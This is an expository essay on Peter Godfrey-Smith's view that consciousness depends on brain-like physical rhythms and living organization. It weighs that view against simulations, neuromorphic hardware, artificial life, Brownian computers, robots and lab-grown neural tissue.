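The match between the form of brain activity and the form of experience is suggestive, but it favours biology less than Godfrey-Smith's argument requires. The feature they share is a single state that many influences can change at once, and a program can have such a state too. In a simulated brain, numbers for vision, posture and mood could all alter the same overall pattern. If the form of the activity explains the form of experience, Godfrey-Smith still has to say why the activity must consist of physical rhythms.

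### Representing a rhythm and having one

Godfrey-Smith argues that a conscious machine would have to physically produce the rhythms, not just represent them as a program does. A program could model a rhythm by storing a number for the voltage at each point in a brain, then repeatedly calculating the voltages a moment later and updating the numbers. The memory addresses would "form a coordinate system", as he puts it, and the computer would write values to them very quickly.

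The numbers would rise and fall as the voltages do, but no physical quantity in the machine has to rise and fall with them. In binary notation, seven is 111 and eight is 1000. If the memory stores each 1 as an electric charge, seven takes three charges and eight takes only one, so a higher simulated voltage can mean less charge in the chip. Neighbouring points in the brain may also be far apart in memory. Godfrey-Smith wants a physical version of the process, perhaps in another material, whose parts have "the right kind of relations" and not just relations that can be mapped onto those in a brain.

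Chalmers replies that this overlooks what happens inside a running computer. The machine's parts affect one another in "genuine patterns of oscillation", so a simulation replicates the structure of the brain's dynamics at a certain level of abstraction, and does not merely represent it. He adds that even if neural rhythms are the basis of human consciousness, it does not follow that every conscious system needs them. A functionalist can say that the structure of the rhythms is what matters.

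Chalmers is right that a running simulation is more than a description. Each set of values stored in the computer helps to produce the next, whereas no entry in a printed table of the same voltages, listed in the same order, would cause the next one. But Godfrey-Smith wants the physical parts themselves to be related in the right way, and the simulation does not meet that requirement. As Chalmers says, they disagree about which level of abstraction matters for consciousness, so they can agree about everything that happens in the machine and still disagree about whether it is enough.

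Chalmers supports the more abstract level with the neural replacement argument, which is weaker if the replacements are only approximate. But what Godfrey-Smith says about spikes raises a difficulty for his own view. When an ordinary computer runs a model of a spiking network, the spikes, like simulated rhythms, are numbers that a processor reads and writes. If those spikes can have "a kind of physical reality" in the hardware, it is not obvious why simulated rhythms cannot.

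Godfrey-Smith could answer that computers can match spikes more closely than rhythms. A spike either happens or does not, and it matters largely because of which cells it affects, so a computer's switches can play a similar role. A rhythm varies continuously and involves many cells at once. This difference is real but one of degree, and he would still need to explain why experience depends on the closer physical match.

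### What the hardware would have to be like

Godfrey-Smith says most about suitable hardware in his 2026 essay. The rhythms would have to be part of the machine, and the sizes and shapes of the machine's parts would have to affect how it maintained those rhythms. The nodes of its signalling network would need something resembling cell membranes. In the 2023 talk, he also asked for networks of interaction alongside the diffuse activity, and for ways for various stimuli to disturb the whole system's state.

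The requirement about size and shape clearly distinguishes such a machine from a simulation. A programmer can double the width of a simulated cell by changing a number, without altering any physical part of the computer. In the machine Godfrey-Smith has in mind, an engineer would have to build a wider part, which would change the rhythm.

A brain's rhythms and spikes continually change each other, and this two-way influence is central to Godfrey-Smith's account. A machine therefore needs more than just any electrical rhythm. Ordinary processors have a clock signal that keeps their circuits in step, but it ticks in the same way whether the computer is modelling a brain or adding up a bill.

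Neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate some physical features of neurons, is the obvious candidate for a better fit to Godfrey-Smith's description. He does not discuss any neuromorphic chip, and how well one fits depends on its design.

A digital chip whose units exchange spikes would have the network but not necessarily anything else. Its units might fire in rhythm, but that rhythm would only be a pattern of spikes, whereas Godfrey-Smith thinks brain rhythms are more than that. An analog chip could come closer if each unit held a voltage that built up and leaked away continuously, which would work a little like a membrane. The units would still need to share more diffuse activity that depended on the chip's physical layout and affected how readily they fired. This would mean using the interference between neighbouring circuits that chip designers normally try to prevent. Electronic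 oscillators that physically synchronize one another would supply a real shared rhythm, but they would also need a spiking network for the rhythm to influence.

None of this looks impossible, and engineers may have reasons unrelated to consciousness to move in this direction. Conventional computers trade efficiency for flexibility, and brain-like designs might recover some of that efficiency.

It would be hard to tell whether such a machine met his requirements, because he doesn't specify how closely its rhythms would have to resemble a brain's, or whether they would have to run at the same speed. To settle those questions, he would need to know what the rhythms contribute to experience, and experiments have not yet shown this even in flies.

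## Living organization, artificial life, robots and lab-grown neural tissue

A machine with its own membranes and rhythms would resemble a living thing, but would it have to be alive to be conscious? Godfrey-Smith's answer has changed over ten years. In 2016 he argued from metabolism, the chemical activity by which a living thing uses energy and materials to maintain itself, and did not yet rely on rhythms.

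### The argument from metabolism

A cell's chemistry happens in water, at a scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. Everything moves at that scale, and water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, in what the biophysicist Peter Hoffmann calls a "molecular storm". Godfrey-Smith says the parts of a cell that make proteins and do its other work are subject to much stronger forces than they can exert. They work by nudging random movements in useful directions, so that vast numbers of mostly pointless changes add up to a consistent result.

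He uses this first against an argument of Leibniz's. Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until we could walk around inside it, as in a mill. He said we would see parts pushing one another, and nothing that could explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that a cell is nothing like a mill, and that we can infer little about what cells can do from intuitions based on large, dry machines. This removes an objection to the view that minds are physical, but it does not show that a mind needs cells.

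Godfrey-Smith next connects metabolism with cognition. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the chemicals it senses now with those it sensed a few seconds ago. It keeps swimming straight if conditions are improving and tumbles into a random new direction if they are getting worse. Godfrey-Smith calls this "proto-cognitive". Bacteria also switch genes on and off through chains of interactions that biologists can describe with "and", "or" and "not". A computer can carry out the same logic, but in a bacterium the logic helps keep the cell going. He thinks a bacterium has a point of view in a richer sense than a digital camera does, because the camera senses and computes but does not maintain itself or control its own boundaries.

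Godfrey-Smith finds that brains, too, have no clear division between processing information and staying alive. Nitric oxide, for instance, spreads through brain tissue and affects how the connections between neurons change, and it passes through blood vessels and supporting cells as well as neurons. A typical AI system processes a great deal of information but has no metabolism. He concludes that such a system can share only the coarse functions of a living mind.

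This is good evidence that the two kinds of activity are entangled in animals, but weaker evidence that they have to be. Godfrey-Smith says that nobody knows how closely they are tied even in the simplest cells, and that there may once have been organisms that metabolized without sensing or adjusting to anything.

Godfrey-Smith did not think that metabolism was enough for experience either. He preferred the view that experience also requires richer sensing and action, which some animals had by the Cambrian period, beginning about 540 million years ago. He did not entirely dismiss the more radical view that every living thing feels something, which one might infer if every living cell has a minimal point of view. The biologist Ernst Haeckel named this position "biopsychism" in 1892.

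### Rosenberg's objection

Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argued that Godfrey-Smith had failed at every stage of his project: making sense of how life arises from physical processes, how the beginnings of cognition arise from life, and how experience arises from cognition in a metabolizing creature. He attributed this largely to the "modularization" of metabolism. If metabolism is a separate module, a neuron needs glucose much as a computer needs electricity, and how it gets energy reveals little about the mind.

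In his *Reply to Rosenberg* (2018), Godfrey-Smith answered that metabolic activities, in the broad sense he had been using, are not isolated from cognitive ones. He added that neuroscientists had begun to explain subjectivity and point of view, partly through the same navigation research that Rosenberg had cited.

The broad sense of "metabolism" helps Godfrey-Smith against Rosenberg because it can include the diffusion of nitric oxide as well as the breakdown of glucose. But it makes his case against machines harder to defend, because the more activities count as metabolic, the more likely it is that an engineer could reproduce some of the important ones in something that isn't alive. A robot also has to keep track of where it is, so research on navigation may explain a kind of point of view that needs no metabolism.

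### Does a conscious machine have to be alive?

In 2016, Godfrey-Smith wrote that the functional profile an artificial mind would have to reproduce "includes living activity". In a 2023 talk in New York, he said that a suitable machine "might not have to be alive", and in 2026 he wrote that it "might not be fully alive".

These remarks conflict less than they seem to, partly because he was addressing different questions. In 2016 he was mainly arguing against the claim that a computer could have experience like a human being's. In 2023 he was asking what would make a machine as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly. He also has a relaxed view of what life is. Living things metabolize, and they also reproduce and evolve, but he thinks it is misguided to ask whether something must do both to be alive. A machine could therefore include some living activity without being fully alive, which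 reconciles the 2026 phrase with the 2016 one. The 2023 remark is harder to reconcile because it allows for a conscious machine that is not alive at all.

Godfrey-Smith did change which biological feature his argument relies on. Bacteria, plants and animals all metabolize, but by 2023 he was saying that nervous systems are special and that "plants and bacteria are out". He now emphasizes the large-scale rhythms of nervous systems, and a non-living device might have something like them. He still held, as in 2016, that a system's material matters because of what it enables the system to do, and that an artificial mind would need a different approach from the usual one in AI.

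Godfrey-Smith is still interested in the link between life and mind. He told 80,000 Hours that it is natural to think of the mind as "an aspect of living activity". In his 2026 essay, he suggests that the goal-directedness of individual cells might be another feature that matters to consciousness and is hard to reproduce in a computer. If he gave that idea more weight, he would probably go back to requiring life for consciousness, because a cell's most basic goal is to keep itself going.

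### Three meanings of metabolism

Researchers in artificial life, who try to reproduce the processes of life in software, robots or chemicals, were arguing about these questions well before 2016. In "Spencer and Dewey on Life and Mind", published in the conference volume *Artificial Life 4* in 1994, Godfrey-Smith formulated the thesis of "strong continuity", that life and mind share an abstract pattern or a set of basic organizing principles. That thesis alone doesn't rule out a conscious program, since a program might share such a pattern. Godfrey-Smith added the physical detail about cells later. According to Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines*, the idea that mind and life are continuous has recently lost support, openly in cognitive science and through neglect in artificial life.

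The philosopher Margaret Boden reprinted Godfrey-Smith's paper in a collection in 1996. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden (1998) separated three things that people might mean by metabolism. The weakest is depending on energy to exist. Software creatures meet this condition. The botanist Tom Ray wrote programs that copied themselves, evolved and competed for computer memory, and they would have vanished if the computer had lost power.

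A more demanding idea is that each individual has its own store of energy, which it uses up by acting and has to replenish. Grey Walter's robot "tortoises" of around 1950, Elmer and Elsie, stopped whatever they were doing to recharge their batteries. Software creatures only simulate using and replenishing energy. The animals in the 1990s computer game *Creatures*, for example, had 255 simulated chemicals and a model of glucose metabolism.

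Biologists mean something stronger still, that an organism uses energy and matter to build and maintain its own body. Elmer and Elsie did not do that, and Boden concludes that neither software creatures nor the robots of her day were alive. She allows that artificial biochemical systems could be, perhaps with an unfamiliar chemistry, though she notes that only carbon may form enough kinds of stable, complex molecules. Researchers at the University of Minnesota have since built a synthetic cell that feeds, grows and replicates, although not everyone would call it life.

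In 2016 Godfrey-Smith used "metabolism" in roughly the biologist's sense, but he was asking what could have experience, whereas Boden was asking what could be alive. He now thinks these questions can have different answers. An artificial bacterium that built and repaired itself would be alive by Boden's standard but not conscious on his 2023 view. The machine he imagines in 2026 could run on mains electricity and depend on engineers for repairs. It would metabolize only in the sense of needing power, but it could still have the rhythms.

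### Brownian computers

Brunet and Halina (2020), in *Minds, machines, and molecules*, argue that some existing machines meet the conditions of the 2016 paper, which they take to be the scale, context and randomness of living activity. Their example is the Brownian computer, a molecular device that uses random thermal motion to compute. Its parts jiggle back and forth between the steps of a calculation, and a slight bias in energy makes them move forward more often than back. Brunet and Halina think molecular computers could be a basis for AI and are candidates for sentience.

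Brownian computers show that a molecular storm can occur outside living things. But the storm is only part of Godfrey-Smith's account. He also wrote that a collection of logical operations "with no metabolic point to them" would be a different sort of thing from what a bacterium does. A Brownian computer that multiplies numbers does nothing to keep itself in existence. One built into an artificial cell to regulate its chemistry would come much closer to what he described, but it would also come close to being alive.

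Godfrey-Smith's later emphasis on rhythms makes Brownian computers weaker candidates for consciousness, because molecules can compute in a beaker without any electrical activity that extends across the whole system. Chemical reactions can produce large-scale patterns in other ways. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, which Boden mentions as an example of order without life, a mixture of two liquids spontaneously forms visible whorls and circles, but nobody supposes that the liquid feels anything. For Godfrey-Smith, large-scale activity has to interact with a network of cells that signal to one another, and a Brownian computer need not have either the activity or the network.

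### Robots and a point of view

Godfrey-Smith's account of animals suggests why good senses bring a robot closer than a language model to having a point of view, though he does not explain this in the 2023 talk. When an animal turns its head, everything it sees shifts, and it has to distinguish that change from movement around it. Biologists call the effect of an animal's own actions on its senses "reafference", and Godfrey-Smith co-wrote a paper on its role in the origin of the self. A robot that moves has to solve the same problem, and it senses and acts from a particular place. A language model that only exchanges text has no body to move and no location in the scenes it describes.

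Godfrey-Smith thinks action is more than a means of perceiving better. He defends this in a commentary on Seth, who is drawn to an ambitious version of "predictive processing". In its modest form, this is a theory of perception in which the brain guesses what is out there and corrects the guess with error signals from the senses. In its most ambitious form, it is the claim that everything an organism does serves to make its sensory input less surprising. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) offers the male funnel-web spider as a counterexample. It can ambush prey from the safety of its den but has to go out into unfamiliar surroundings to mate, so a male that always avoided surprise would leave no offspring. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether they timed it well, so success cannot make their later sensory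 input less surprising.

Seth had answered a similar objection by saying that living things must let some things change in order to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith points out that reproduction is not a way of keeping anything the same. A spider that stays in its den is stable but leaves no offspring.

The dispute bears on how one might make robots more lifelike. In *Mind the matter*, Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte (2022) build on the 2016 paper and recommend soft, vulnerable robots that must keep their bodies within a narrow range of safe conditions, so that what happens to them matters to them. Such a robot might have a counterpart of thirst or breathlessness, which Godfrey-Smith regards as candidates for the most basic kinds of feeling. But a robot that did nothing except stay stable would have only part of what he finds in an animal's life. Harrison and colleagues also reject tying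 cognition to neurons and look for it throughout the living body. Godfrey-Smith was sympathetic to that approach in 2016, but he has since moved towards giving nervous systems a special role, at least in experience.

If a robot could sense and act as well as any animal, the issue for Godfrey-Smith would then be "the physical nature of the control system". An ordinary processor would not have a brain's rhythms, but an engineer could replace it with hardware that did, without changing the robot's cameras or limbs. Connecting a language model to a robot body might give it more of a point of view, but it would still run on the same chips. Godfrey-Smith is unsure how the two parts of his account, the point of view and the rhythms, fit together, so he cannot say how much a point of view would matter without the rhythms.

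### Lab-grown neural tissue

Cerebral organoids are small clumps of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. In the 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith calls them "a different matter" from AI systems and says that they may pose practical problems quite soon. Organoids are artificial in that people make them, but they consist of living neurons, which already have membranes, ions and metabolism. Researchers have also recorded rhythmic electrical activity in them. Godfrey-Smith's doubts about computers therefore give no reason to doubt that an organoid could be conscious.

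An organoid has no body. Without eyes or limbs, it may have little or no point of view, however brain-like its activity is. In 2016, though, Godfrey-Smith wondered whether he was prejudiced in associating experience with active, mobile animals. He wrote that "more windowless and self-absorbed lives" might be equally plausible bases for it. He was thinking of the soft-bodied sea creatures that lived before the Cambrian, whose nervous systems may mainly have coordinated their own bodies. Organoids are even more isolated from their surroundings than those animals were, but if he was right to worry about prejudice, this isolation is not a decisive reason to think that they feel nothing.

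Hybrids of neurons and electronics can supply some of what an organoid is missing. In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs launched the CL1, which keeps lab-grown human neurons alive on a chip. Electrodes stimulate the cells and record their responses, so a programmer can connect them to a simulated world in which their activity has consequences. Godfrey-Smith says that hybrids may become a practical problem "when they have enough on the neural side". He does not say how much is enough, and the number of cells cannot be all that matters. A fly's neurons belong to a brain that evolved to control a body, whereas the same number in a dish might do very little together. It would also matter whether the neurons produced rhythms that organized their own signalling, or only passed signals to software that did most of the processing.

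### No sharp boundary

Organoids, hybrids and some robots may fall in the grey area that Godfrey-Smith expects between conscious and non-conscious systems. He distinguishes two ways consciousness might come in degrees. On "weak gradualism", a sharp line separates systems that feel nothing from systems that feel something, and differences of degree begin above the line. On "strong gradualism", there is no such line. He thinks strong gradualism is likelier because consciousness probably evolved gradually, which suggests, though it does not imply, that animals alive today have it to different degrees.

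Some scientists would object that experience evolved late, along with sophisticated abilities that few animals have. Much of what a human brain does involves no feeling, and people with certain kinds of brain damage can act on visual information while denying that they see anything. An animal might therefore perceive and move without feeling anything. Godfrey-Smith replies that the later abilities may have transformed an older, simpler kind of experience. Sudden pain and the feeling of being short of breath do not seem to depend on an elaborate model of the world, and he thinks they may be much older than abilities that require one.

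It is hard to understand how a creature could be partway between feeling nothing and feeling something, since even a very faint pain is felt. Godfrey-Smith admits that the low end of the scale is hard to think about, and attributes this to our inability to imagine being such a simple creature.

Strong gradualism leaves his verdict on ordinary computers largely intact. Some men are plainly not bald, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. In the same way, a system with neither the rhythms nor a point of view could be plainly not conscious. Organoids, hybrids and machines that have some of the relevant features are the difficult cases. Someone who gives an organoid a 50 per cent chance of being conscious may lack information. But if strong gradualism is true, someone could know everything about how the organoid works and still have no correct answer to give.

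In a September 2025 talk, summarized in UCTV's *Evolution and Animal Minds with Peter Godfrey-Smith* (2025), Godfrey-Smith also asked whether experience is a single feature that varies or a cluster of distinct traits. If it is a cluster, a robot with keen senses and an organoid with strong rhythms might each have traits the other lacks, and it might make no sense to ask which is closer to being conscious.
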